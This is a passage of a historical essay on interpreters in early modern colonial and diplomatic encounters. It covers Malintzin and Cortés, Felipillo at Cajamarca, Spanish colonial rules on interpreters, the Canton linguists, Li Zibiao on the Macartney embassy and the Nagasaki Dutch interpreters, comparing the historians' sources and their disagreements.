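Cortés reported that Moctezuma greeted him by accepting Spanish rule. In the version of the speech in PBS's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, Moctezuma says that his people were foreigners led to Mexico by a chieftain, who left and returned to find that they had married local women and built villages. In the rest of Cortés's version, Moctezuma recognises the Spanish king as the lord his people had been expecting and promises obedience.

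The main Nahuatl version is in Book 12 of the Florentine Codex. According to World History Commons, Sahagún based the book on the accounts of indigenous elders. He and his collaborators drafted it in the 1550s, and the surviving manuscript dates from the 1570s. Sahagún also supplied a Spanish version beside the Nahuatl, and Lockhart translates both into English in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16*.

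| Passage | Nahuatl version | Sahagún's Spanish version |
|---|---|---|
| Moctezuma's greeting | He bows deeply. | He prostrates himself. |
| What earlier rulers foretold | Cortés would come to get to know his city and sit on his seat of authority. | Cortés would come to rule these realms and take his throne. |
| The palace | Go and enjoy it, and rest. | Take the palaces, and rest in them. |

Sahagún's version is closer to a surrender, although he worked from a written text and did not depend on Malintzin. A translator could therefore make courteous Nahuatl sound more submissive without her help. Modern translators also differ. Lockhart has "you have come", while the American Historical Association's *Mexica Accounts of Moctezuma Meeting Cortes* has "you have returned", which makes Cortés sound more like a lord reclaiming his throne.

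Matthew Restall, a historian of the conquest, reads the speech as an example of lordly courtesy. A host who says "my house is your house" does not expect to lose it, and Moctezuma could likewise offer his throne without giving it up. *Moctezumas Messengers Greet Cortes* (Fitch 2004) reproduces a codex passage, set months earlier, in which envoys aboard Cortés's ship call Moctezuma the "deputy" who governs the city for him. This supports Restall's reading if "deputy" was a conventional courtesy. But the envoys also call Cortés a god, so the elders may have added to both scenes a prophecy that they came to believe after the conquest.

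Townsend also rejects the idea that Moctezuma surrendered, and thinks the Spaniards may have misread him, deliberately or not. Cortés had a strong motive to misread him. He had exceeded the terms of an exploratory mission, and by the time he wrote to the king, the Aztecs had driven him out of their capital. If Moctezuma had already accepted the king's authority, Cortés could present their resistance as rebellion and his war as lawful.

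Nobody recorded the Spanish that Malintzin used. She may have translated the polite phrases literally and left Cortés to misunderstand them. Townsend emphasises her command of formal speech, whereas the historian Inga Clendinnen doubts that an enslaved woman could have fully understood exchanges between rulers. But a literal translation would not explain why Cortés's version includes a chieftain and his foreign followers, who do not appear in the Nahuatl speech. Cortés probably composed most of the surrender himself, drawing on the polite Nahuatl phrases. This conclusion is uncertain, because the elders recalled the speech after decades of Spanish rule, and Cortés may have heard the migration story on another occasion.

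Cortés's answer was also misleading, but this time the interpreter may have translated it accurately. In the Nahuatl account, Cortés speaks in a "babbling tongue" and tells Moctezuma through Marina not to be afraid, "for we greatly esteem him". Soon afterwards, he took Moctezuma prisoner.

### Felipillo and Martinillo at Cajamarca

In November 1532 Pizarro reached Cajamarca, where the Inca ruler Atahualpa was camped after defeating his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war. Atahualpa entered the town square on 16 November. The friar Vicente de Valverde approached him with an interpreter and told him to accept Christianity and, in several accounts, the authority of the Spanish king. In most accounts Atahualpa looked at Valverde's book and threw it down. The Spaniards then attacked and captured him.

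*El destino del Tahuantinsuyo en manos de un intérprete* (Ferreiro Vázquez, 2013) compares accounts by men on Francisco Pizarro's expedition with those of later chroniclers who were not there. The expedition members include Pizarro's brother Hernando, his relative Pedro Pizarro and his secretary Francisco de Jerez, along with Miguel de Estete and Diego de Trujillo. The later chroniclers include Juan de Betanzos, Antonio de Herrera and Garcilaso de la Vega.

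| Writer | Date of account | Interpreter in the square | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernando Pizarro | 1533 | Not mentioned | None |
| Jerez | 1534 | Unnamed | None |
| Estete | About 1535 | Martinillo | None |
| Betanzos | 1551 | Unnamed | The interpreter called Valverde a son of the Sun |
| Trujillo | 1571 | Unnamed | None |
| Pedro Pizarro | 1571 | Martinillo | None |
| Herrera | 1601–1615 | Felipillo | None |
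| Garcilaso | 1616 | Felipillo | The Trinity became four |

Only two men on the expedition, Estete and Pedro Pizarro, named the interpreter in the square, and both said it was Martinillo. (Plötz counts only Estete, but Ferreiro Vázquez quotes Pedro Pizarro naming Martinillo as well.) Neither mentions mistakes in the interpreting, but this is weak evidence that it was good, because most of the Spaniards knew too little Quechua to notice any. Hernando de Aldana, a soldier who knew some Quechua, might have noticed mistakes. Pedro Pizarro places him beside Valverde, but none of these accounts records his opinion of the interpreting.

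Betanzos, by contrast, knew Quechua and heard testimony from Incas who had been present. In his version, the interpreter told Atahualpa that Valverde and Pizarro were sons of the Sun, that the Sun commanded him to obey Pizarro, and that the "painting" in the book confirmed this. Plötz suggests that Felipillo was adapting the message to Inca religion after Atahualpa had rejected a closer translation. Even so, this would have changed the message seriously, because Valverde had come to replace that religion. But Betanzos wrote nearly twenty years later and did not name the interpreter.

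Garcilaso, the son of an Inca princess and a Spanish officer, was born in 1539, seven years after the meeting with Atahualpa. He wrote that the interpreter, Felipillo, had learned poor Quechua in Tumbes and rough Spanish from soldiers, and repeated what he heard "like a parrot". When Felipillo had to translate that God was three and one, he supposedly added the numbers and told Atahualpa that there were four. Garcilaso did not accuse him of malice in this account. He admitted that Quechua had no words for the Trinity, the Holy Spirit, faith or grace, so a more fluent interpreter would also have struggled.

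Garcilaso's claim to authority rested partly on his command of Quechua and Spanish. Coca Vargas (2022), in *Comunicación e interpretación en los Comentarios reales (1609) y en Historia general*, notes that Garcilaso leaves interpreters out of some conversations that go well, including an earlier visit by Atahualpa's brother to the Spaniards. These omissions made Felipillo's failures more conspicuous. Herrera disagreed with Garcilaso about Felipillo's ability, writing that Felipillo's time in Spain had made him very skilled in Spanish.

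Pizarro's men were already waiting in the buildings around the square. A clearer translation would have helped Atahualpa understand Valverde's demand, but would not have made it easier to accept.

### The accusation at Atahualpa's trial

Atahualpa tried to buy his freedom with gold and silver. Pedro Pizarro says Martinillo interpreted the offer. In 1533 Francisco Pizarro had Atahualpa tried and executed over Huáscar's death and an alleged plot to revolt. Garcilaso, drawing on Gómara, says Felipillo interpreted for the indigenous witnesses at the trial.

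The accusations of deliberate mistranslation are stronger here than for the meeting in the square. Pedro Pizarro calls Felipillo a "demon" and writes that he twisted the testimony because he was in love with one of Atahualpa's women. Betanzos says that Atahualpa caught his wife Sancta with an interpreter, who then spread a rumour that the Inca was raising an army. Guaman Poma accuses Felipillo of failing to pass on Atahualpa's plea for justice and mercy, again because of a woman.

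Pedro Pizarro had been on the expedition, but he did not write his account until 1571. The three writers may have been repeating the same gossip, and without a transcript, Felipillo's translation cannot be compared with the witnesses' own words. Some accounts say that Felipillo confessed to mistranslating when Diego de Almagro, Francisco Pizarro's partner, was about to execute him for encouraging an indigenous revolt during an expedition to Chile. This confession is poor evidence because Felipillo was facing death and it suited the Spaniards who had killed Atahualpa after taking his treasure.

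In *Primeros contactos Quechua-castellanos*, Rojas argues that Pizarro and his men had already decided to kill Atahualpa, so Felipillo's poor translations neither hastened nor could have prevented his death. But the Spaniards were divided. According to Plötz, Hernando Pizarro opposed the execution and wanted Atahualpa sent to Spain or Cuzco, while Valverde pressed for his death. If Felipillo did spread rumours of an approaching army, he gave Valverde's side a useful argument, but Francisco Pizarro made the decision.

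### Traitor, victim or strategist

Malintzin's allies and employers admired her. Tlaxcalan pictures of the conquest show her directing events, sometimes drawn larger than Cortés, and Díaz wrote of her with reverence. After Mexico became independent in 1821, writers and painters portrayed her as a temptress and traitor, and *malinchista* came to mean someone who prefers foreign things to Mexican ones.

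Calling Malinche a traitor assumes that she owed loyalty to the people Cortés conquered, and it is hard to see why she would have. Fitch (2004), in *Moctezuma Learns of Malinche*, reproduces a passage from the Florentine Codex in which Moctezuma learns that "a woman of our people" is with the Spaniards. But she came from outside the Aztec Empire, and Townsend thinks some of her own people probably helped to enslave her.

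From the 1960s, feminist writers such as Rosario Castellanos defended Malintzin as a victim. They took her enslavement seriously, but their view can understate her own decisions. Karttunen and Townsend see those decisions as part of an effort to survive, and Townsend gives more weight to her diplomatic skill. A historian who calls her a strategist has to assume that she had real alternatives and could foresee some of the consequences. She may have had both by the time she reached the capital, but she had much less choice when the people of Potonchán gave her to the Spaniards. She left no account of her motives.

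Felipillo's name is also an insult for a traitor. In 2011 Isaac Humala, father of Peru's president, called the former president Alejandro Toledo a "Felipillo" on television. But the interpreter himself came from the northern coast, which Atahualpa had conquered only shortly before the Spaniards arrived, so he may have wanted to harm Atahualpa without thinking of himself as a traitor.

### Spanish colonial rules

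As the Spaniards set up courts, interpreters began to influence property claims and criminal cases as well as diplomacy. *Leyes de Indias* (2007), an online text of the colonial code's chapter on interpreters, contains laws from 1529 to 1619. The earliest, which predates the meeting at Cajamarca, forbade interpreters travelling on official business to take jewels, clothing or food from indigenous people. An offender could lose his property and be banished.

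A law of 1537 recognized that court interpreters had reported things that indigenous speakers "did not say", or had changed their words, and that many people had lost their cases as a result. It allowed anyone who did not know Spanish to bring a Christian friend to check the interpreter. This safeguard worked only if indigenous speakers could find a Christian who knew both languages and dared to contradict a court official.

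In 1563 Philip II required interpreters in the high courts to swear to interpret clearly, "without concealing or adding anything", and to favour neither side. An interpreter who broke his oath could be punished for perjury, have to pay damages and lose his post. The king also banned them from accepting gifts, even food and drink offered freely, and made offenders repay seven times the value.

The king also fixed interpreters' fees. An interpreter earned two *tomines* (a quarter of a peso) for each witness who answered a list of more than twelve questions, and one *tomín* if the list was shorter. For work outside the town, he received two pesos a day. To keep interpreters from controlling access to the court, other rules barred them from hearing indigenous litigants in private, writing their petitions or representing them, and required them to bring litigants straight to the court.

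According to another law in the chapter, governors were appointing their own servants as interpreters, even when the servants did not know the language. The law required an examination and the approval of the town council or indigenous community. These laws show which abuses the Crown recognised, but they are poor evidence of how often judges enforced the rules. An indigenous litigant might have needed a second interpreter to report a bad one.

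## Interpreters between Qing China and Britain

The Spanish laws punished interpreters for their own misconduct. At Canton (now Guangzhou), the main port for China's trade with Europe, Qing officials also held interpreters responsible for what foreign merchants did.

### The linguists of Canton

English traders called these interpreters linguists. Fordham (2024), in *Linguists, state, and commerce in the Pearl River Delta, 1500–1700*, traces them to the Portuguese trade of the sixteenth century. Most were of mixed descent and spoke Chinese and Portuguese. A visiting merchant hired one for his whole stay, usually several months, to translate, negotiate and arrange business. The linguist also answered to officials for the merchant's behaviour. By threatening linguists, and sometimes using violence against them, officials could control foreigners without dealing with them directly.

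Earlier historians often called the linguists corrupt because they did government work while trading for profit. Fordham argues that the Chinese state deliberately relied on their commercial interests to extend its control over the trade.

According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, pidgin English became the usual language of the Canton trade after the 1730s, and the trade's interpreters, known as linguists, also needed Cantonese, Mandarin and written classical Chinese. Foreign merchants complained that the linguists were useless as translators and usually took important documents to the hong merchants, the licensed Chinese traders who handled foreign business. But the Qing court forbade foreigners at Canton to study Chinese, so few of these merchants could judge a linguist's work.

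*Custom House & Hoppo*, from Visualizing Language Contact, explains that foreigners could approach the Hoppo, the superintendent of customs, only through the hong merchants. Rules of 1831, reprinted in Grant's *The Chinese cornerstone of modern banking* (2012), applied the same principle to the governor. A foreigner with important business had to give a petition to a senior hong merchant. If he took a crowd to the city gate over a commonplace matter, he would lose a month's trade.

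A petition, or *bing*, was a request from an inferior to a superior. Qing officials used humble language towards their superiors too. The governor and his colleagues sent the 1831 rules to the emperor "prostrate praying" that he would read them, while the order passing the rules down to the hong merchants included the words "Oppose not". A foreign merchant ranked far below a governor, so any request he made had to be humble. A linguist who turned an angry complaint into a plea may have been protecting himself, but he was also putting the complaint in the only form an official would accept.

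### James Flint's petition

In 1740 a British captain left a boy named James Flint in China to learn the language, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *James Flint*. Flint became the only fluent Chinese speaker at the East India Company's Canton trading post. In 1759 he bypassed the hong merchants and sailed north with a petition to the Qianlong emperor complaining about the Canton customs officials.

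The petition partly worked. The court punished the corrupt officials but also imprisoned Flint for three years. Language Log's *Death to Chinese language teachers* reports that the government executed two Chinese merchants who had helped him write the petition, and that officials blamed his teacher, Liu Yabian, for the trouble.

In January 1760 the emperor approved new rules for Canton. Grant reprints two English translations of them. Foreigners could employ Chinese people only as linguists or compradors (purchasing agents), and linguists had to help enforce this limit. Anyone who carried letters into the interior for foreigners faced punishment, but the rule set no penalty for the foreigner who wrote them. The rules mention Liu in a passage about Chinese who traded with European money, so officials may have objected to his business dealings as well as his language lessons.

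### How Li Zibiao joined the Macartney embassy

In 1792 the British government sent George Macartney to China to ask for a permanent ambassador in Beijing, more trading ports, lower duties and an island base. He wanted his own interpreter but found nobody in Britain who knew Chinese. Macartney cared more about trust than language skill, according to *The Perils of Interpreting by Henrietta Harrison* (Dessein, 2022), a review of the main modern book on the embassy's interpreters. He also wanted to avoid anyone connected with the East India Company.

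Macartney's secretary, George Leonard Staunton, found Li Zibiao at a college in Naples that trained Chinese Catholic priests. Li came from north-western China and had left for Italy as a boy, although the Qing prohibited Christianity and travel to the West. After twenty years in Europe he knew Latin and Italian well. Staunton persuaded him to join the embassy by promising that it would use its influence to help persecuted Christians. Li was independent of the Company but had strong ties to the Church, and he had reason to expect this help in return for his work.

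Other Chinese priests travelling with the embassy left it at Macao, but Li went on to the court in a British uniform and powdered wig, calling himself Plum, which is what his surname means. Harrison's *On the Interpreters Whose Words Directed Chinese and British History* describes the audience with Qianlong in September 1793. Macartney spoke in Italian, which Li put into simple, respectful Chinese, and Li gave him the emperor's replies in formal Italian. For Staunton, Li interpreted into Latin.

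Staunton's son, George Thomas, was twelve and had been learning Chinese for about a year. When Qianlong gave him a purse, he managed a few words of thanks. His father wrote the official account of the embassy, and the boy got much of the credit for interpreting. However, *The Perils of Interpreting*, a Jesus College, Cambridge report of a lecture by Harrison, confirms that George Thomas translated only a few sentences. The boy also wrote notes in Chinese to court officials for his father, but Pamela Crossley writes in the London Review of Books that the recipients could never quite make them out.

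The boy wrote in his diary that the British went down on one knee as the emperor passed and "bowed our heads down to the ground". Someone later crossed out "down to the ground". Macartney's own account, which he meant the king to read, mentions kneeling on one knee but not bowing. Before he sailed, British newspapers had mocked him as a man who would grovel to the emperor, so he had good reason to leave out the bow.

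### How the emperor's letters reached London

The embassy received Qianlong's two edicts to George III in Chinese, Manchu and Latin, and one of its members translated them into English. Lawrence Wang-chi Wong, a historian of translation, has compared the versions. His book on the embassy is the subject of Cao (2025), in *Translation Issues in the History of Sino-British Relations*. In the English text of the first edict, the "Celestial dynasty" became "this country". The translator also used "friendly" or "friendliness" three times and "affection" or "affectionate" three times. The result reads like a letter between equals, although Qianlong regarded the king as a vassal.

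Two French missionaries in Beijing, Louis de Poirot and Nicholas Raux, translated the second edict into Latin. Poirot described the work in a 1794 letter to Macartney. An official read out a rough Chinese draft one sentence at a time, because only he could decipher the handwriting. The missionaries added terms of respect for George III, since the Chinese treated European kings "like their petty Chiefs". They did not dare change the substance, because the court might send someone to check the Latin.

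Poirot had a reason to present himself as a friend to Britain, since Macartney had complained about the translation. But Wong finds that the Chinese was indeed more condescending than the Latin. At least for the second edict, Poirot's account also counts against Crossley's view that Li did most of the work of translating the emperor's letters.

Although Poirot and Raux had made the emperor's edict more polite in their translation, Macartney wrote to Heshen, the chief minister, that the translator might have weakened the emperor's friendly expressions, and asked for warmer ones. Wong reads this as a tactful protest against the edict itself, since Macartney could blame a translator without offending the emperor.

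In London, Henry Dundas, the minister responsible for the embassy, left no recorded reaction to either edict. Wong thinks he was calm because the English translations sounded friendly. Macartney may have contributed too, because he sent Dundas more than a hundred pages of enclosures without pointing out that the Qing regarded Britain as a vassal.

### The request that Macartney denied

On 3 October 1793, Li gave Heshen a note from Macartney with six requests about trade. In the second edict, Qianlong refused all six and a seventh, for freedom to preach. Macartney told Songyun, the official escorting him south, that he had never asked for this, and the English text of his note contains no such request.

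Li admitted in a letter to his superiors in Naples that, when he delivered the note, he had added a spoken request on behalf of Chinese Christians. He might have exaggerated his services to the Church, but his account is convincing because the emperor answered a request that was not in the written note.

The request kept changing after he made it:

| Source | What the British were asking for |
|---|---|
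| Macartney's note in English | Nothing about religion |
| Li's spoken addition | Chinese Christians should be able to live in peace and follow their religion |
| The edict in Chinese | Foreigners should be able to preach freely |
| The edict in Latin | The ambassador wanted to spread the English religion |
| Songyun's report of his talk with Macartney | Westerners already in China should be able to practise their religion |

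Poirot and Raux suspected a mistake when they reached the request, because they knew the British cared only about commerce. The official told them to translate what he had read out. They assumed that a British ambassador would want to promote his own Church, so they turned a Catholic priest's request into one for Protestant missions.

Li was also the only interpreter on 21 October, when Macartney raised the matter with Songyun. Macartney wrote in his journal that he denied having made any religious request. In Songyun's report to the emperor, Macartney admits having asked on behalf of Westerners already living in China, and denies only that he wanted the British to preach in Beijing. Wong concludes that Li altered the denial to hide what he had done. This is likely, but less certain than the first alteration. Wong finds other exaggerations and false statements in Songyun's report, so Songyun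 may have changed the answer himself.

### Li as a mediator

Harrison gives a more favourable account of Li's work in *A faithful interpreter?*, where she argues that he was in effect a mediator who moved between the two parties and helped each accept the other's position. He could do this because he was usually the only interpreter present. Harrison told the journalist Paul French that an interpreter working at speed must decide which points matter most, and that each small decision affects whether the parties agree.

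If Wong is right about the talk on 21 October, it is a good example of this kind of mediation. Macartney believed he had corrected a mistake, Songyun believed he had heard an acceptable explanation, and the court asked no more questions. But Li had caused the problem he was smoothing over, and he was protecting himself as well as the embassy. Harrison accepts that Li's personal and religious interests could affect the negotiations, which is why she thinks loyalty mattered so much. She and Wong disagree mainly about how much weight to give Li's success in keeping both sides on good terms, and less about the facts.

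His mediation did not win Macartney any of the concessions he sought. *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III* (Harrison, 2017) uses more than six hundred Qing documents published in 1996 to show that the emperor saw the embassy mainly as a security threat. After refusing the requests, the emperor ordered coastal governors to strengthen their defences and told the Canton customs not to give British merchants any excuse to complain. More exact interpreting would hardly have persuaded him to give Britain the island it had requested.

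### Staunton's return in 1816

George Thomas Staunton returned to Canton in 1799 as a clerk for the East India Company, which later made him its interpreter. In 1810 he published an English translation of the Qing legal code. Abbattista (2023), in *The Perils of Interpreting*, explains that Staunton avoided strictly literal translation and tried to convey the overall meaning in readable English. His choices could favour his employer. *Jurisdictional Politics in Canton and the First English Translation* (2023) argues that he presented legal compromises at Canton as concessions the Qing made from their harsh laws, and left out the Company's part in creating disorder there.

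In 1816 Staunton returned to Beijing with a second British embassy, under William Amherst. British troops had landed at Macao in 1808, and British warships were cruising off the south coast. The new emperor, Jiaqing, insisted on the full kowtow, which meant kneeling and bowing repeatedly with the head to the ground. When Qing officials asked whether Macartney had performed it in 1793, Staunton refused to give a clear answer.

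Staunton was now a witness as well as an interpreter. Saying that Macartney had kowtowed would weaken Amherst's case for refusing, but denying it risked contradicting the emperor, who had stood beside the throne at Macartney's audience. Jiaqing wrote a contemptuous comment about Staunton on an official report, and the embassy left without an audience. Harrison told French that Staunton had seen two good friends exiled to Xinjiang, in the far west of the empire, and that the Qing threatened him with the same punishment. He returned to England in 1817.

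### Missionaries and government interpreters

Robert Morrison, a Protestant missionary who translated the Bible and compiled a Chinese dictionary, interpreted alongside Staunton in 1816. Missionaries like him had learned Chinese to spread their religion, and British employers could use them without depending on the linguists. When the East India Company lost its monopoly in 1834, the British government took over relations with the Canton officials and appointed Morrison as its first interpreter. His son succeeded him.

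Morrison translated word for word, and Crossley describes some of the results as stilted or impenetrable. Staunton complained that the British interpreters of the 1830s translated Chinese words in "their most offensive sense" and predicted that this would lead to war. He was defending his own method, but his complaint was reasonable, because a translator who always chose the harshest meaning could make a routine order sound like an insult.

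War came in 1839, after the Qing moved to stop British merchants from importing opium. The interpreters probably deserve little of the blame for a conflict over such a profitable trade, and Harrison herself says negotiations may succeed or fail mainly because of the underlying issues. In April 1840 Staunton, by then a member of Parliament, voted for the war.

### The dispute over *yi*

The best-known dispute about offensive translation was over *yi*, a word Qing officials used for Europeans. British officials took it to mean "barbarian", and in the 1858 Treaty of Tianjin they obtained a ban on using it for the British in Chinese official documents.

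Lydia Liu, a scholar of Chinese and comparative literature, argues that the insult was largely a product of the encounter. She calls *yi* a "super-sign", a word whose meaning came from being paired with a foreign word rather than from its history in Chinese. Once the British decided that *yi* meant "barbarian", Chinese officials could not use it without insulting them, whatever the officials intended.

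The 1760 rules give her some support. An English translation from the time, in the Company's records, has "Foreigners" where a 1966 translation has "foreign barbarians". By 1831, the English version of the new rules used both "foreigners" and "outside barbarians". English readers therefore did not always see the word translated as an insult.

But the British did not invent the harsher translation. Fordham finds that Portuguese translators sometimes used *bárbaros* for *yi* early in the trade. He prefers "foreigner" to "barbarian" but considers neither word entirely satisfactory. Officials could also express contempt without *yi*, which a milder translation of that word would not have softened. In the 1831 rules, the governor and his colleagues called the foreigners deceitful and crafty, and compared controlling them to a charioteer restraining and soothing his horse.

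### What the two governments failed to learn

Li knew more about Europe than almost anyone at the Qing court. During the embassy, he wrote to an Italian friend that the embassy's ultimate aim was a port near Beijing where only the English could trade. Yet after Macartney left, he served Catholics in a remote part of Shanxi, where he lived in hiding until he died in 1828. Chen (2024), in *The Perils of Interpreting*, notes that some people in China knew a good deal about the West, but that little of this reached the emperor and his ministers. People who shared what they knew risked exposing their own forbidden contacts.

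Britain had a similar problem, though fear was a smaller part of it. The British Library had Chinese books that nobody could read, and Macartney prepared for the embassy by reading missionary accounts that were about a century old. The danger to Chinese teachers made the language harder to learn, but British officials also neglected the experts they had. In 1823 Staunton gave away his Chinese books, discouraged by the public's limited interest in China.

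Qing envoys agreed a peace treaty in 1842, so Harrison slightly overstates the case in saying that, by the end of the war, the Qing could find nobody on their own side willing to interpret or negotiate. But without a trusted interpreter of their own, the envoys had little chance of checking what the British interpreters told them.

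## The hereditary Dutch interpreters of Nagasaki

Unlike the Qing, the Tokugawa shogunate (the military government that ruled Japan until 1868) had a large body of interpreters who answered to its own officials. From 1641 the only Europeans it allowed to trade in Japan were the Dutch East India Company's men, whom it confined to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. The shogun and his councillors were far away in Edo (now Tokyo), and most of what they heard from the Dutch came through the interpreters.

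### Families who interpreted and kept watch

Before the move to Dejima, the Dutch hired their own interpreters. Afterwards the governor of Nagasaki employed them all. Posts passed from father to son, much as they did among the dragoman families of Istanbul. However, *The Study of the Dutch Language in Japan* (de Groot, 2005) cites an estimate that about half the members of the interpreters' guild had joined by adoption.

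The guild had senior interpreters, junior interpreters and apprentices. Engelbert Kaempfer, a German physician who lived on Dejima from 1690 to 1692, wrote that there were four seniors and four juniors, while a modern historian gives seven seniors and as many as thirty-two juniors. During the two or three months when ships were in port, temporary interpreters raised the total to as many as 150, though there were never more than twenty Dutch traders on the island.

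Members of the interpreters' guild swore an oath to report anything suspicious, avoid discussing Christianity and have no private contact with the Dutch, according to Tanaka-van Daalen's *Communicating with the Japanese under Sakoku*. In 1695 the guild gained the senior rank of inspector. The inspector watched both the Dutch and his fellow interpreters, and the Dutch called him a *dwarskijker*, or spy.

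The interpreters also earned extra income from the trade, which is the subject of *The Privileges of Working with the VOC* (2014). In the early 1670s, the only interpreter fluent in Dutch, Shizuki Magobei, also helped the Company buy copper and camphor. He seems to have put his own business first, and the Dutch turned against him. But because the interpreters depended on the trade for income, they quite often took the Dutch side against the authorities.

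Every official Dutch request went first to the two interpreters on duty that year, who passed it to the governor's office, usually in a diluted form. This protected the Dutch from breaches of etiquette but also made it hard for them to complain about the interpreters. In 1672 the head of the Dutch post decided against complaining because his complaint would "have to be translated by the very culprits".

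Three years later the Company's governor-general in Batavia (now Jakarta) wrote to the governor of Nagasaki, accusing the interpreters of deceiving the Dutch. He sent the letter in triplicate in case the interpreters hid the original, and asked permission for Dutchmen to learn Japanese and do their own interpreting. The governor agreed. The Dutch translation of his reply ended with an extra passage, probably by the interpreters, in which they denied any deliberate wrongdoing and complained about how the Dutch treated them.

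In 1684 the Dutch took a servant named Moses to Edo because he spoke Japanese and could check on the interpreters. Whenever he spoke Japanese, the interpreters pretended not to understand him. In 1687 the head of the post who had taken Moses to Edo suggested that a man who hid his knowledge of Japanese would be more useful.

### How news reached Edo

In return for permission to trade, the shogunate expected the Dutch to supply foreign news, at first mainly about Portuguese and Spanish plans against Japan. In 1666 it ordered them to supply the news in writing. The result was the *fūsetsugaki*, literally a "report of rumours". Matsukata, in *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism*, describes how the interpreters produced one:

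1. A Dutch ship arrived, usually in summer, with letters from Batavia for the head of the Dutch post.
2. The interpreters questioned him about events abroad.
3. They drafted a report in Japanese.
4. He signed it.
5. The governor of Nagasaki immediately sent it to Edo.

Samurai Archives' *Fusetsugaki* adds that the governor and the interpreters each received a copy. The head of the post changed every year and could rarely read Japanese, so his signature was poor evidence that the report matched what he had said.

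The Dutch could omit information when they answered the questions, and the interpreters or the governor could omit more when they prepared the report. Each had reasons to do so. In 1689 the Dutch governor-general told his representative in Nagasaki to describe the "brutal" actions of two Catholic kings, James II of England and Louis XIV of France, hoping to turn Japanese policy in favour of the Dutch. Nagasaki officials had local interests to protect. Tanaka-van Daalen mentions that their 1802 reports to Edo described a shipwrecked vessel from Macao, a Portuguese base, as a ship from Ambon.

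For much of the seventeenth century, the Japanese could compare Dutch news with news from Chinese junks. In 1683 the governor learned from a junk out of Siam that Chinese troops had taken control of Cambodia. He sent interpreters to ask the Dutch about it and was angry that the Dutch had not reported it. From the next year, the Dutch reported news from Siam more diligently.

This check weakened after 1715, when the shogunate limited junks from Siam to one visit a year. By mid-century, few junks from Southeast Asia were coming to Nagasaki. The shogunate still got news of China through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, but it depended on the Dutch for news of anything west of China.

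### The war in Bengal

Herbert Vermeulen, the head of the Dutch post, wrote to Batavia on 12 November 1758 about fighting between the English and the Bengalis. Matsukata compares this letter with the annual reports to Edo.

| Who received the news | Account of events in Bengal |
|---|---|
| The governor-general in Batavia, 1758 | The weavers have fled, so the Company cannot buy enough silk. This is also a good excuse for not importing a silk that makes no profit, and may help the Dutch get permission to send an extra ship. |
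| Officials in Nagasaki, 1758 | The troubles in Bengal have prevented the Dutch from bringing enough silk. |
| Edo, report of 1758 | Nothing. |
| Edo, report of 1760 | The Bengalis are in conflict with the English, who have long traded there, and goods from the region are scarce. |
| Edo, report of 1766 | The English have won, Bengal has ceded land to them, and there is peace. |

The Dutch gave a true account of the fighting but hid their own interest in it. Vermeulen wrote that the Japanese, cut off from other nations, would believe almost everything the Dutch told them. He added that the Japanese thought the Bengalis were suffering because they had let in so many European nations, and that they would have been safe with the Dutch alone, a view the Dutch did not contradict.

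Vermeulen was boasting to his superior, so he may have exaggerated how easily he persuaded anyone. But if he was right, officials in Nagasaki had drawn a serious political lesson from the war and did not pass it on. Matsukata concludes that they thought the matter too unimportant to report. Vermeulen was writing in November, so he may have discussed the war with them after the summer's report had gone, but this would not explain why Edo heard nothing in 1759. Even in 1760, Edo received the news as an explanation for a shortage of goods.

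### Napoleon's brother joins the family

The Dutch had more to hide after French troops occupied the Netherlands, because their standing in Japan depended on appearing to represent a strong, independent country. According to the report of 1809, the Dutch royal family had adopted Louis Napoleon, a brother of the French king, and he had taken the throne. In fact, Napoleon had made his brother king in 1806, and in 1810 he removed him and annexed Holland. According to the report of 1817, however, Louis had died and the Prince of Orange, a relative of the previous king, had succeeded him.

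Matsukata attributes these changes to the Dutch, who had a clear motive. But the interpreters may also have influenced the adoption claim, since many of them had been adopted into their own families and would have found adoption a natural way to explain a foreign heir.

The story became harder to maintain as other Europeans reached Nagasaki. A Russian envoy came in 1804 and a British warship in 1808. The interpreters questioned Hendrik Doeff, the head of the Dutch post, on the governor's behalf about matters such as where the Prince of Orange was living. Doeff decided to admit that the prince was in exile in England. Matsukata warns against assuming that officials in Nagasaki believed whatever Doeff told them, though those in Edo still had little background knowledge with which to judge it.

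### Medicine, astronomy and grammar

Because the interpreters were almost the only Japanese who could talk to the Dutch, they were the first to take an interest in European science. They ordered books, received others from the Dutch surgeon, and kept a small library just outside the gate to Dejima. Other people could not own such books until 1720, but de Groot dates the first official record of Dutch book imports to 1754.

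The interpreters were reluctant to teach anyone else Dutch. Around 1650, when the surgeon Caspar Schamberger was teaching medicine, they gave his students a mixture of Dutch and Portuguese words in Japanese script instead of teaching them Dutch. A century later, the interpreter Nishi Zenzaburō told the Edo physician Sugita Genpaku that Dutch was too difficult to be worth studying. The interpreters had sworn to keep national secrets and may have thought the language was one. They also knew that their livelihood depended on being the only people who understood it.

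Nishi may also have been speaking from experience, since most members of the guild never learned Dutch well. They memorised phrases, and many could not read the alphabet. The first known Japanese work on how to translate Dutch appeared in 1792, about 150 years after the guild began. It was an appendix to an astronomy book that the senior interpreter Motoki Ryōei had translated. Motoki struggled even to spell Dutch words in Japanese script, which had no sign for a *b* on its own, so he wrote a *b* at the end of a syllable with the sign for *bu*.

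Sugita ignored Nishi's advice, and in 1774 he and other physicians published a translation of a Dutch book on anatomy. The interpreters did not translate it, but they had taught Maeno Ryōtaku, who did most of the work. According to the National Diet Library's *Activities of Dutch Studies*, Maeno led the translation because his Dutch was the best, although he refused to have his name on the book. He had studied with the Edo scholar Aoki Kon'yō in 1769 and with the Nagasaki interpreters the following year. Aoki had asked senior interpreters about Dutch script and collected their answers.

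The physicians had shown that scholars in Edo could translate a Dutch book without an interpreter present. But their translation was full of errors and omissions, and de Groot considers it to have been unreliable until the scholar Ōtsuki Gentaku and a former interpreter, Baba Sajūrō, corrected it years later.

The Edo scholars had lacked a knowledge of Dutch grammar. Shizuki Tadao, a retired guild interpreter, worked through a Dutch grammar by William Séwel and explained its concepts in Japanese. Manuscripts based on his work set out the parts of speech and the tenses, so that a reader could analyse a sentence instead of guessing its meaning from the individual words. Baba took Shizuki's method to Edo, where he complained about how little help he got from the guild. Another retired interpreter, Ishii Shōsuke, played a key part in compiling one of the first two good Dutch-Japanese dictionaries.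 By about 1810 the Edo scholars could do without the guild, largely because former members had shared what they knew.

### New translators and the Siebold affair

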